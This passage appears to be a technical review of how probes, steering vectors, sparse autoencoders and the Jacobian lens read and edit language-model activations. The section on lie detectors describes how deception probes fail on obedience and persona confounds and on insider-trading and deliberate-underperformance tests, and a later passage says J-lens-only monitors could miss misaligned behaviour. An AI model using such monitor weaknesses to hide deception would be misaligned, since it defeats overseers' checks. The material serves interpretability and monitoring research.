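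Here n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of regularization, a penalty on large weights. With λ = 0, a component that barely varies can get a huge weight from a tiny accidental covariance. A positive λ prevents this by keeping the denominator away from zero. As λ becomes very large, the weights become proportional to the covariances alone. For a yes-or-no label, the vector of covariances points in the direction of the mean difference, so a heavily regularized probe has nearly the same direction as the mean difference.

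To test how regularization affects steering, Emneby and colleagues trained probes on 8,000 prompts about people born in the twentieth century. They then replaced one person's value along the probe direction with another's and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth changed to match. The unregularized probe predicted birth years best on its training data, but editing along its direction left the squared error at 13.7, the same as with no edit. Editing along the regularized probe's direction reduced the error to 7.1.

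A test on held-out names would have exposed the bad probe in this case. But in a small transformer trained on an artificial task, the unregularized probe predicted the target well even on new data, and steering with it still had almost no effect. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing λ by its effect on steering. Their theory doesn't cover logistic regression, which most probes use.

### What a probe learns to detect

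A probe will use any cue that predicts the label in its training data. For example, a truth direction learned only from affirmative statements also picks up whether a sentence is affirmative or negated, according to earlier work described in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026). Adding negated statements to the training data separates truth from negation. Published deception probes tested in *Position* (2026) often fired on harmless sarcasm or recitation.

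von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the cues that earlier probes had learned. One of their tests separates truth from obedience. It asks a model for 7 + 6 in square brackets, then offers a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones. Another test puts true and false answers after the same persona prompt, such as an instruction to be a staunch flat-earther, so that the prompt can't give the label away. The table shows AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for most of the earlier probes and for a new one that von Klinski and colleagues trained.

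| Training examples | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat format | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True statements after honest or untruthful instructions (PCA) | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Nearly the same data (logistic regression) | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 0.141 |
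| 129,776 responses that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| New probe, trained on statements plus forced wrong answers | 0.976 | 1.000 |

An AUROC far below 0.5 means that a probe consistently ranked the obedient falsehood as more truthful than the disobedient truth. More data didn't prevent this, since the probe trained on the largest set scored lowest on the obedience test. The choice of method can also matter on nearly identical data, as the second and third rows show, although von Klinski and colleagues chose the layers for those two probes differently.

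For the new probe, von Klinski and colleagues added questions where the system prompt tells the model to answer incorrectly. The training set includes both possible answers to each question, labelled by whether they are true, so the obedient answer is always labelled false. The perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising because the training data targeted that confound. The improvement on the persona test is better evidence, since the training data contained no personas. Other confounds probably remain. On the newer Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all the confound tests but scored only 0.171 on the persona test.

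Another approach is to limit which parts of the activation a probe can use. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) took a probe trained on role-played deception and tested it on insider trading and deliberate underperformance. When restricted to 8 to 15 principal components chosen by a search, the probe did almost as well as one trained on the new task. The original training data evidently contained the right signal, mixed with misleading ones. But the search used labelled examples from the new task, which a team often won't have.

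### SAE features

A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions at once. Its encoder turns an activation into a list of feature values, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)
ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ sets most feature values to zero. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping few features active. An SAE usually has far more features than the activation has numbers. One SAE for Gemma 2-2B has 65,536 features for activations of 2,304 numbers.

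Each feature has a row in W_enc for detecting it and a column in W_dec for adding it to an activation. These two vectors differ because features overlap. Suppose two features have the decoder columns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). An activation with 3 units of the second feature and none of the first is (1.8, 2.4). Using the first feature's decoder column as a detector gives a false reading of 1.8, while its encoder row, (1, −0.75), correctly gives 0. The decoder column is better for steering because adding (1, 0) adds one unit of the first feature and nothing else, while adding the encoder row would also remove about 0.94 units of the second.

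SAE training optimises for accurate reconstruction and sparsity, without accounting for how much a feature matters to the model's behaviour. A concept that contributes little to reconstruction may therefore not get a feature. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that an important concept can also be spread over several features, in which case a monitor that uses only one of them would miss some cases. The paper adds that its SAE-based method works only on model families with trained SAEs.

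A feature's label can mislead too. Often a language model writes the label based on texts that activate the feature. A label made this way may not describe the effect of adding the feature. In the study of assistant personas, the features closest to the helpful end of the direction had labels such as "Medical and health-related content" and "tokens that carry topical or content meaning". Neither explains much about being an assistant, and the labels came from mostly English text. Hiramatsu and colleagues instead label their vectors by steering with each one and having a language model compare the responses with unsteered ones.

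### Token position, layer and length

The same examples and method can give different vectors, depending on where the researcher records the activations. In one test in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026), steering towards moods worked about 73% of the time with vectors taken from the marker that opens the next speaker's label, and 99% of the time with vectors taken from the marker that closes it. The paper's own method uses attention to choose a token separately at each layer.

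Researchers can also extract a vector from the wrong token by mistake. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) found that a fixed position often landed on padding or on the end-of-sequence token, so it used the closing parenthesis after the answer letter instead. Hiramatsu and colleagues avoid choosing a position by averaging over all response tokens, although this gives long responses more influence. The position for steering is a separate choice from the position for extraction, and *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) gives the two different symbols.

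Middle layers tend to work best for steering. In Im and Li's experiments on a 32-layer Llama model, performance rose until about layer 13 and then declined. Choosing a layer by detection accuracy can select one that is too early. Von Klinski and colleagues normally took the earliest layer with the best validation score, but for two of the older probes this gave layers 4 and 5 of an 80-layer model. Classes that can be separated this easily in the first few layers probably differ in their wording. For those two probes, they chose the layers with a separate deception dataset instead, which gave layers 22 and 36.

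A vector's length also matters. A mean difference has a natural scale, because adding it once moves the average negative activation to the average positive one. Scaling it to length 1, as in *Selective Steering* (2026), discards that scale. A classifier's vector has no such scale, so researchers commonly set its length to the standard deviation of the activations along it. In Im and Li's corrigibility data, the resulting vector pointed in a similar direction to the mean difference but was much shorter. They tried multipliers only up to 3, so the classifier's weaker steering may be partly due to its vector's length. To make strengths comparable, Hiramatsu and colleagues set every vector's length to a chosen fraction of the average length of the negative activations.

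### Hybrid methods

Zhao and colleagues use an SAE to remove noise from activations before computing a mean difference or training a probe. They find the SAE features whose average values differ most between positive and negative examples, set all the others to zero, and reconstruct the activations. They then add back the SAE's reconstruction error, so any noise in that error remains.

On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the steering success of mean differences by 4 to 10 percentage points for five of six concepts and lowered it by 2 points for refusal. Each concept had only 50 test prompts, so these gains amount to two to five prompts, and they come from the best of four settings. The results for probes were mixed, and for coordination with other AIs, success fell from 24% to 12% even in the best setting.

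Hiramatsu and colleagues use an SAE to split a mean difference into parts. They match each positive activation with the most similar negative one, subtract, and train a small SAE on the differences. Its decoder has no constant term, so it must rebuild every difference entirely from its learned vectors. A direction computed from unsafe and safe responses contained components related to refusing, and removing those components changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

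Researchers can also use gradient descent to train a vector that produces the output they want. Im and Li describe one method that maximizes the probability of chosen sentences and another that favours a desired sentence over an undesired one. Emneby and colleagues trained a direction so that swapping readings along it would produce the right decade of birth. Its squared error was 6.4, slightly lower than the regularized probe's 7.1, and the two directions were 26 degrees apart. This training optimizes the effect of an edit directly, but it needs a known correct output for each example.

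Another hybrid method decomposes a data-derived vector into J-lens vectors. For the assistant direction, the first token chosen was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 of the 31 languages. Applying the logit lens to the same direction gave nothing interpretable. The tokens least aligned with the direction included Chinese words for "eternal" and "ancient", so it may also capture the literary style of the role-played responses. However, these lists describe only a small part of a vector. When Gurnee and colleagues approximated each of their concept vectors with 16 J-lens vectors, the approximation typically accounted for 6% to 7% of the variance.

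## What the mathematics predicts about reading and steering

The best direction for detection is not necessarily the best for steering, because detection depends on how activations vary and steering depends on how later layers use them.

### A worked example

In a simple example, each activation consists of two numbers. The average activations for texts with and without the concept differ by Δμ = (1, 1). Within each class, the two numbers are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 4 and 0.25. The output is the score of one token minus the score of another. It equals the first number, so the second has no effect on it.

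A push of length 1 along w then changes the output by w₁. For detection, what counts is the gap between the two average readings divided by the standard deviation of the readings within a class. This ratio, d′, determines the AUROC:

d′ = (w · Δμ) / √(wᵀΣw)
AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| Direction | Vector of length 1 | Change in output per unit of push | AUROC |
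|---|---|---|---|
| Token direction | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Principal component of randomly paired differences | (0.99, 0.13) | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Mean difference | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Fisher discriminant | (0.06, 1.00) | 0.06 | 0.93 |

The ranking for steering is the reverse of the ranking for detection. The token direction uses only the first number, where the classes differ by 1 and the standard deviation is 2, so the readings overlap heavily. The Fisher discriminant, Σ⁻¹Δμ = (0.25, 4), depends almost entirely on the second number, where the same difference of 1 is two standard deviations. No linear detector does better on these classes. But steering with the Fisher discriminant to raise the output by 1 moves the second number by 16, or 32 standard deviations. For the same increase, the mean difference moves the second number by 1, or two standard deviations.

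The principal component comes from a recipe in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025): subtract the activations in each pair, flip the sign of each difference at random, and run PCA on the results. The random signs bring the average close to zero, so it no longer matters whether the PCA software subtracts it. If the texts are paired at random, each difference contains the noise of two texts, and PCA looks for the main direction of this matrix:

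[ 8 + 1  1 ]
[ 1  0.5 + 1 ]

The 8 and the 0.5 are noise, and the ones come from the concept. The 8 dominates, so the component follows the noisy first axis. The component steers well only because the output depends on that axis. If the output depended on the second number instead, the component would change it by 0.13 per unit of push and the Fisher discriminant by almost 1. The mean difference would still change it by 0.71. The example therefore shows that a high AUROC is no evidence about steering unless one also knows what the output depends on. It doesn't prove that good detectors steer badly, although Sadeghi and Becker did find such a gap in real models.

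### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they interpret brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues describe a recording with two channels in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). The first channel contains a brain signal plus heartbeat interference, and the second contains only the interference. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second channel from the first, which gives the weights (1, −1). The second channel therefore gets as large a weight as the first, although it contains none of the signal. A surgeon who used these weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

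Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter. A filter has to amplify the signal and also cancel everything that interferes with it. They call the way the signal appears in the recording a pattern, which here is (1, 0). For a single linear detector w, they prove that multiplying by the covariance of the data turns the filter into its pattern, up to scale:

pattern ∝ Cov(h) w

In the worked example, if both classes are equally common, the covariance matrix over all texts has variances of 4.25 and 0.5 and a covariance of 0.25. Multiplying this matrix by the Fisher discriminant, (0.25, 4), gives (2.06, 2.06), which points along the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker prove that the product points along the mean difference in general. The best linear detector and the mean difference are therefore the filter and the pattern of the same concept.

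The two are parallel for every possible concept only if activations vary equally in all directions. It isn't enough for the numbers in an activation to be uncorrelated, as they are within each class of the worked example.

The distinction also matters for ablation. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) shows that removing a filter from the activations disables one detector but leaves information that another linear detector can use. Removing the pattern makes the class averages equal, so no linear detector can tell the classes apart. In the worked example, ablating the Fisher discriminant reduces the difference between the classes on the output axis only from 1 to 0.93, and a new detector would still reach an AUROC of 0.63. Ablating the mean difference reduces the gap to zero and the AUROC to 0.5.

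The erasure method LEACE uses both vectors. It measures the concept with the filter and subtracts the measured amount along the pattern. But in experiments on image classifiers, Fel and colleagues found that a detector using squares and products of activations could sometimes still recover a concept after such an erasure.

The argument for the pattern assumes that the concept varies independently of everything else in the example texts. Choosing a pattern over a filter therefore does not remove a confound such as text length.

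Some researchers already use a different vector for each task. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the mean difference to trace which parts of a model produce a concept, and a covariance-corrected version only to measure how accurately the concept can be read.

### Why detectors for the same concept can be nearly perpendicular

For a given set of texts, a concept has one mean difference but can have a huge number of equally good detectors. Suppose w detects the concept and activations hardly vary along two other directions, z₁ and z₂. All three are mutually perpendicular unit vectors. The detectors w + 10z₁ and w + 10z₂ then rank texts almost exactly as w does, because the added parts add nearly the same amount to every reading. Yet their cosine similarity is 1/101, or about 0.01.

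Used as steering vectors, both would push the activation mostly in directions where it normally doesn't move. Emneby and colleagues' unregularized probe fits this description, since it predicted birth years well but editing along it had no effect. By the same argument, a small cosine similarity between two probes is weak evidence that they detect different things. Comparing their readings on the same texts is a better test.

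### The steepest direction for a token

The token direction won the steering comparison because it is the gradient of the output: it records how fast the output rises with each number in the activation. A J-lens vector does the same for a middle layer, averaged over contexts. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, consider adding a small vector δ to the residual stream. They sum the resulting changes in a token's score over the present and later positions and average over contexts. To first order, and with the model's final rescaling held fixed, the total is

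v · δ, where v = Jᵀu

Here u is the token's row in the unembedding matrix and J is the average Jacobian. The dot product of v and δ equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. For a push δ of a given length, it is largest when δ points the same way as v, so the J-lens vector v is the direction in which the token's score increases fastest on average.

As with unembedding rows, pushing along one token's J-lens vector also changes other tokens' scores, each in proportion to the dot product of that token's vector with the first. The gap between two tokens' scores grows fastest along the first token's J-lens vector minus the second's.

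The steepest direction also depends on how one measures the length of a push. Suppose a score equals h₁ + h₂, so the steepest direction is (1, 1). If we double the first number everywhere and halve the weight that later layers give it, the model computes the same function, but the steepest direction becomes (0.5, 1), which is (0.25, 1) in the old coordinates. Murphy and Brostow point out that only the dot product v · δ stays the same under such changes. If one limits how unusual the push is, measured by δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, instead of its length, the best push is Σv. This is the same kind of multiplication that turns a filter into a pattern.

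The reading from a J-lens vector estimates how strongly an activation promotes a word, but this does not make the vector a good detector. In the worked example, the corresponding direction had the lowest AUROC of the four.

### Which directions the Jacobian lens favours

In October 2026, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which effects survive when Jacobians are averaged. For any direction v of length 1, they split the strength of the lens's response into three factors:

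‖Jv‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The magnitude, a, is the average size of the change that a small push along v causes in the final residual stream. It is large if the push grows from layer to layer and persists across positions. The lag coherence, ρ_τ, is 1 if the change is the same at every later position and 0 if the changes cancel out. The context coherence, ρ_c, measures agreement between contexts in the same way. For example, if a push causes a change of size 2 at every position, but the change has the opposite sign in one context out of four, then a = 2, ρ_τ = 1 and ρ_c = 0.5, and the lens's response is 1.

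The lens therefore gives more weight to a direction for a document's topic than to one for word type, which changes from one word to the next. It gives little weight to a direction whose effect depends on the context. A direction for deceptive intention might be an example, if the intention leads to different words in each case, but Ostrow and colleagues did not test this.

Each token's J-lens vector is a mixture of the favoured directions. A direction contributes more if the lens responds to it strongly and if its effect on the final residual stream aligns with the token's unembedding row.

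None of the three factors depends on how much activations vary along a direction. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the lens selects can account for almost none of the variance or almost all of it. This is consistent with the small share of variance in the J-space, and it explains why PCA, which uses only variance, can find entirely different directions.

They tested the theory on four open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They fitted lenses on 512 Wikipedia articles, took the 50 directions with the strongest response from each lens, and measured the three factors on news, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes. The lens directions were consistently more coherent than random ones, and all three factors declined from the strongest direction to the weakest. Directions from PCA and two other methods showed much less order, though the PCA directions had surprisingly large magnitudes.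 In Qwen3-14B, the PCA directions matched the lens directions in magnitude after the fifth direction.

The formula guarantees a large product of the three factors on the text used to fit the lens. The preference also carried over to other kinds of text, which the formula does not guarantee. Ostrow and colleagues also trained small transformers on an artificial task where they could set each factor separately, and the lens nearly always ranked the hidden variables in the predicted order. On the open models, they used only one layer and one fitting dataset, and they studied the lens's strongest directions instead of the token vectors a safety team would use.

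### Small pushes and average contexts

The results on J-lens vectors concern slopes, which describe only small changes. Yan and colleagues note that the approximation holds over only a narrow range wherever the slope changes quickly. But steering often uses large steps. Murphy and Brostow, for example, add vectors of the same length as the typical activation in their steering tests.

An average slope can also be wrong for a particular prompt. If a push raises a score by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the average slope is zero, even though the push changes the score in every context. Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 Jacobians for each of their four models and found that the average looked different from the individual ones.

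They also dispute Yan and colleagues' account of the lens as a best linear prediction, because it assumes that activations are Gaussian, but in real models a few activations are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The three-factor formula avoids this problem because it follows directly from the definitions.

### What happens as the push grows

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse pushes of any size in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each concept is a separate set of tokens, each context belongs to one concept, and the model has learned the training probabilities perfectly. Steering adds α times a mean difference just before the token scores. This gives

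p_α(token) ∝ p(token) × e^(αM(token))

M is the token's average log-probability after the positive examples minus its average after the negative ones. Any token that is more likely after the positive examples has a positive M, even if it is unrelated to the concept, so a confound in the examples carries over to the output.

Take a context where "joyful" has M = 2, "pleasant" has M = 1 and every other token has M = 0:

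| α | "joyful" | "pleasant" | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| 1 | 23% | 26% | 51% |
| 2 | 59% | 24% | 17% |
| 3 | 84% | 13% | 3% |

A token gains probability while its M is above the current average and loses probability once it is below. The probability of "pleasant" therefore rises and then falls, even though the token belongs to the target concept. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens follow this pattern, while the probability of the target concept as a whole keeps rising along an S-shaped curve.

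They also derive the cost in cross-entropy, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. For small α, the increase is

½ × Var(M) × α²

where the variance is an average over contexts. There is no term proportional to α because the unsteered model already makes the best possible predictions, so a push in either direction makes them worse. In the example, α = 0.1 raises the two target words by 2.1 percentage points in total and costs 0.0015, while α = 0.2 raises them by 4.4 points and costs 0.0062. Doubling a small push thus roughly doubles the benefit and quadruples the cost.

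Park and colleagues predict that steering leaves independent concepts unchanged, whereas in this model other concepts can lose probability as the target gains it. They define concepts differently, so that a word can be both French and female, while each token in this model belongs to only one concept.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in real transformers, the output eventually depends only on v and not on the prompt as α grows. This happens because later layers rescale their input before using it, so what they add stays limited while αv keeps growing. The most likely tokens are then those that the logit lens would show for v itself. When the researchers steered towards joy with α = 200, these tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". For lying, they included "absurd", "thieves" and "truth".

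Experiments on eleven language models mostly agreed with the theory. Token probabilities showed the predicted bumps, and cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text rose in a U-shape around α = 0 and levelled off at large values of α. The share of responses that expressed the concept usually followed an S-shaped curve. In some of the exceptions, punctuation became the most likely token and the text degenerated.

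Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which the output starts to degenerate. Below that limit, a team can choose the α that makes the concept most frequent without exceeding a fixed increase in cross-entropy. Because the bumps peak at different strengths in different contexts, they also suggest adapting α to each prompt.

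## Experiments that separate a concept's token part from the rest

The J-lens vector for a word is, on average, the direction that raises that word's score most steeply. J-lens vectors account for only a small share of a data-derived concept vector. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tested how much of the concept vector's effect comes from that share. They split concept vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5 into the J-lens share and the remainder, then edited the model's activations with each part separately.

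### Splitting a concept vector

Each vector was a mean difference computed from the "Tell me about {concept}" prompts. The J-lens part approximated this vector using 16 J-lens vectors and accounted for 6% to 7% of the variance. The remainder was the original vector minus the J-lens part.

Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item from one of fourteen categories, such as sports, and then name it in a single word. If it was about to say "Soccer", for example, they swapped soccer for another sport at every token position. They chose only replacements outside the model's ten most likely answers and counted a swap as successful if the replacement reached the top five. Swaps succeeded in 88% of trials with pure J-lens vectors, 59% with the J-lens parts of the concept vectors, and 5% with the remainders.

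All the edits had the same size, so the experiment compares the effects of the J-lens part and the remainder at equal length. In the whole vector, the J-lens part has 6.5% of the variance and only about a quarter of the length, and the remainder is almost four times as long as it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the J-lens part contributes twelve times as much when someone steers with the whole vector.

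Even the 5% might depend on J-lens vectors, because later layers could respond to the remainder by writing the concept's J-lens vectors into the residual stream. To test this, the researchers ran the model without an edit and recorded the coefficients of the relevant J-lens vectors at every position and layer. They then made the edit and reset those coefficients to the recorded values as the model ran. With the coefficients clamped, the remainder had no effect.

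This control is weaker than it looks for a naming task. In the last layers, the J-lens vector for "Rugby" is nearly the same as the word's unembedding row, so clamping the vector's coefficient there nearly fixes the word's score. The clamp would therefore stop the model from saying "Rugby" regardless of how earlier layers had represented the sport.

A second experiment gave a similar result. The researchers added a vector to the model's activations on the user's message, told the model that someone might have implanted a thought there, and asked what it detected. The J-lens part led to correct reports nearly as often as pure J-lens vectors did. The remainder led to few correct reports, even at several times the strength. In a forum comment, Viswanath describes a small independent test that injected one concept inside the J-space and another outside it. The model named only the one inside,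 although a tool that translates activations into text could decode both.

### Does token steering only change words?

All such experiments are open to the objection that counting how often the model says a word favours J-lens vectors, because a J-lens vector is by definition a direction that makes a word more likely. Murphy and Brostow tested how reliably these vectors promote their own words. They added vectors for 300 words about halfway through the layers of each of 19 models, which had 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of the models, 92% to 100% of the vectors made their own word the most likely of 1,500 candidates. In the other model, Qwen3-8B, 52% did so at that depth and 98.7% did so 73% of the way through the layers.

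The 88% success rate in the naming task is therefore weak evidence that the "Rugby" vector represents the sport rather than a tendency to output its name. A better test changes a concept that the model needs but never outputs, as in the earlier example where swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the number of legs from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions of this kind, swapping the hidden concept made the answer that matches the new concept the model's top choice 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

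Gurnee and colleagues then repeated the split on 90 two-step prompts. For each hidden concept, they averaged activations over prompts that imply it through different clues, and subtracted the average over all the concepts. A combination of 25 J-lens vectors accounted for 10% to 15% of the variance in the resulting vectors.

| Task and measure of success | Pure J-lens vectors | J-lens part | Remainder | Remainder with clamp |
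|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item: target in the top five | 88% | 59% | 5% | No effect |
| Two-step question: matching answer comes first | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The remainder did much better on the two-step questions, which suggests that the naming task exaggerated the difference between the parts. The J-lens part still succeeded about twice as often. The clamp is also more informative here, because it fixes the hidden concept, such as China, and leaves the answer free to change. Most of the remainder's effect disappeared under the clamp, so that portion probably passed through the concept's J-lens vectors.

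Such a swap could also work without changing any reasoning, because the "ant" vector might contain a little of the vector for "6" and so promote the answer directly. The researchers compared swapping hidden concepts with swapping answers at different depths. The concept swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which would be hard to explain if it worked by adding the answer.

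An arithmetic example makes the same point. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 changed the top answer to 70 (63 + 7), and replacing 21 with 63 changed it to 133 (63 × 2 + 7). A vector that only promoted the word "63" would not have produced either answer.

Removing a J-lens vector can make its word more likely. In 63 prompts, a sentence hinted at a concept, such as France, and the model had to name something else of the same kind. Ablating the concept's vector in the early-middle layers made the model name the forbidden concept about five times as often. When the task was to name the hinted concept, the same ablation had little effect. The early vector apparently encodes which concept to avoid. Ablation in later layers made the word less likely in both tasks, as the objection would predict.

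These results show that J-lens vectors can change more than words, but the effect varies a lot by topic. In one test, the researchers made the same swap, such as France for China, in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent. Country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, but swaps of number words never succeeded. Across all four topics, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 did at double strength. Swaps tended to fail where the original concept's vector was only weakly present, so a team could read the activation first to judge whether a swap is likely to work.

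### Mean differences can do the same job

The split compares two parts of one vector, so it doesn't show that token-anchored directions are better than data-derived ones in general. Gurnee and colleagues also edited the arithmetic example in Opus 4.5 with ordinary mean differences. They took the average activation over prompts where an intermediate result had another value and subtracted the average over prompts where it had the true value.

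Adding such a vector to replace 21 changed the answer at around 71% depth but had no effect much earlier or later. Replacing 42 worked at around 79%, and replacing 49 worked only in the last few layers. The Jacobian lens showed the three numbers at the same depths. Mean differences don't use the unembedding matrix, so this agreement is good evidence that the lens found where the model computes each number.

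The data-derived template lens allows a closer comparison of the two families. Its formula is essentially that of the Fisher discriminant. Swaps with template-lens vectors succeeded slightly less often than swaps with J-lens vectors on one set of single-token concepts, and slightly more often on another. This is surprising because the Fisher discriminant was a poor steering vector in the earlier worked example. One likely reason is that each template comes from passages where the model is about to say the word, so the choice of data already favors directions that affect the output. Under idealized assumptions, the formula gives approximately the J-lens vector.

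Template vectors clearly worked better than J-lens vectors for concepts longer than one token. Replacing the template vector for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German, but swapping the J-lens vectors for the names' opening fragments did not.

### What the remainder contains

The remainder has little effect on what the model reports, but it carries information that the model uses. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. They removed the J-lens part from a mean-difference probe for Python code, then measured the reading of that probe and the J-lens reading for "python".

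The instruction typically raised the J-lens reading by several standard deviations but left the probe within about one standard deviation of its baseline. Text that had the property raised the probe by three to six standard deviations. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense raised a tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking.

This difference matters for monitoring. A J-lens reading for "deception" might rise because someone asked the model to think about deception, and might stay low on a deceptive text if the task doesn't require the model to name what it is reading. A probe without the J-lens part would be less sensitive to the instruction and might respond better to the text itself. The experiment covered only programming language, tense, part of speech and capitalization, so whether this holds for deception is unknown.

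The same division appears in steering. The researchers gave the model eight passages and swapped the vector for each passage's language with the vector for another language, editing only the tokens of the question. When they swapped Spanish for French, the model said that a Spanish passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in its language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed a French sentence inserted into it. A team that checked this edit by asking the model about the language would conclude that it had worked, even though the model still wrote in the original language.

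A lens readout doesn't show how concepts relate to each other, and the J-space itself may lack this information. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested this on three open models using probes that predict which entity fills which role. The J-lens method passed the paper's replication check on all three, but probes on the J-space did no better than probes on a random subspace of the same size. Even with the most favourable regularization, accuracy was 0.645 for the J-space and 0.678 to 0.724 for random subspaces.

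### Removing the J-space

If flexible reasoning depends on J-lens vectors, removing them should damage it while leaving more routine processing intact. At each token position, Gurnee and colleagues removed the activation's component along each of the ten most active J-lens vectors. They kept any vector whose token was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would not simply delete the answer. The "light", "medium" and "heavy" versions of the ablation differed in how many layers they covered.

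| Effect on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost none, even with heavy ablation | Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD), judging whether a sentence is acceptable (CoLA), sentiment, odd one out |
| Score falls well below that of the unablated Haiku 4.5 | Two-step questions, trivia (TriviaQA), analogies, Caesar ciphers, translation, summaries, sonnets |
| Much greater loss without written steps than with them | School mathematics problems (GSM8K), counted as two tasks |

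The mathematics result fits the theory well, because a model that writes down its intermediate results has less need to hold them in its activations. The ablation also changed the next-token prediction much less on ordinary text than on two-step questions.

The split among the other tasks may have a simpler explanation. Most of the surviving tasks require the model to choose or copy an answer, while most of the damaged ones require it to produce one. MMLU and TriviaQA both test knowledge, but only TriviaQA requires the model to supply the answer. The exception for likely next tokens doesn't protect words that the model plans to write later, so the ablation may have removed parts of longer answers. The researchers also ablated random directions, but only on the two-step questions and ordinary text. Doing so on all fourteen tasks would help to test this explanation.

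Either way, some useful computation continues without the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misaligned behaviour might too, if training reinforced it enough. A monitor that used only J-lens vectors could then miss it.

### Why a small part has a large effect

Later layers respond unusually strongly to J-lens vectors. To measure this, the researchers passed vectors of length 1 through the next layer's feed-forward block (MLP). They calculated the gain by dividing the length of each output by the median for random directions, so a gain of 1 is typical of a random direction. J-lens vectors had a gain of about 1 in the first third of Sonnet 4.5, about 10 in the middle layers, and a lower gain near the end. Directions that individual neurons write to the residual stream had a gain near 1 throughout.

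This could explain how a part with a quarter of a vector's length dominates the vector's effect. With a gain of 10, that part would produce a response of 2.5, while the remainder, with a gain of 1, would produce a response of about 1. This is only a rough guide, because feed-forward blocks are nonlinear and normally receive a full activation instead of one isolated vector.

Attention heads, the units that move information between positions, also copy J-lens vectors. Switching off the 1% of middle-layer heads that were best at this copying cut the rate at which the model reported an injected concept from 54% to 9%. Switching off random heads in the same layers did not reduce the rate. The damage was fairly specific, since switching off the copying heads changed the model's top next-token prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

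Gurnee and colleagues scored a million SAE features by how sharply each one's decoder column singles out a few tokens when read through the J-lens. Feed-forward blocks amplified the top 1% most and responded to the bottom half about as they did to random directions. In the early part of the middle layers, they amplified the top 1% even more than the J-lens vectors.

The researchers suggest that these features are closer to the directions the model uses, because they don't have to correspond to single tokens. For a team with a trained SAE, this favours combining the two families by using SAE features as the directions and the Jacobian lens to select them. However, a high gain shows only that the next block reacts strongly to a feature. The experiment did not test whether steering with that feature changes the intended behaviour.

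### A partial replication on an open model

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the paper and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One reviewer was Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, using a lens fitted on 25 prompts.

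| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item that the model is about to name | Weak positive effect |
| Finding and swapping the English concept behind a foreign word | Replicated |
| Identifying the intended word behind a spelling error | Replicated |
| Word associations | Low scores, but relevant words ranked well above others |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the hidden concept |
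| Planning a rhyme, and arithmetic | Failed |

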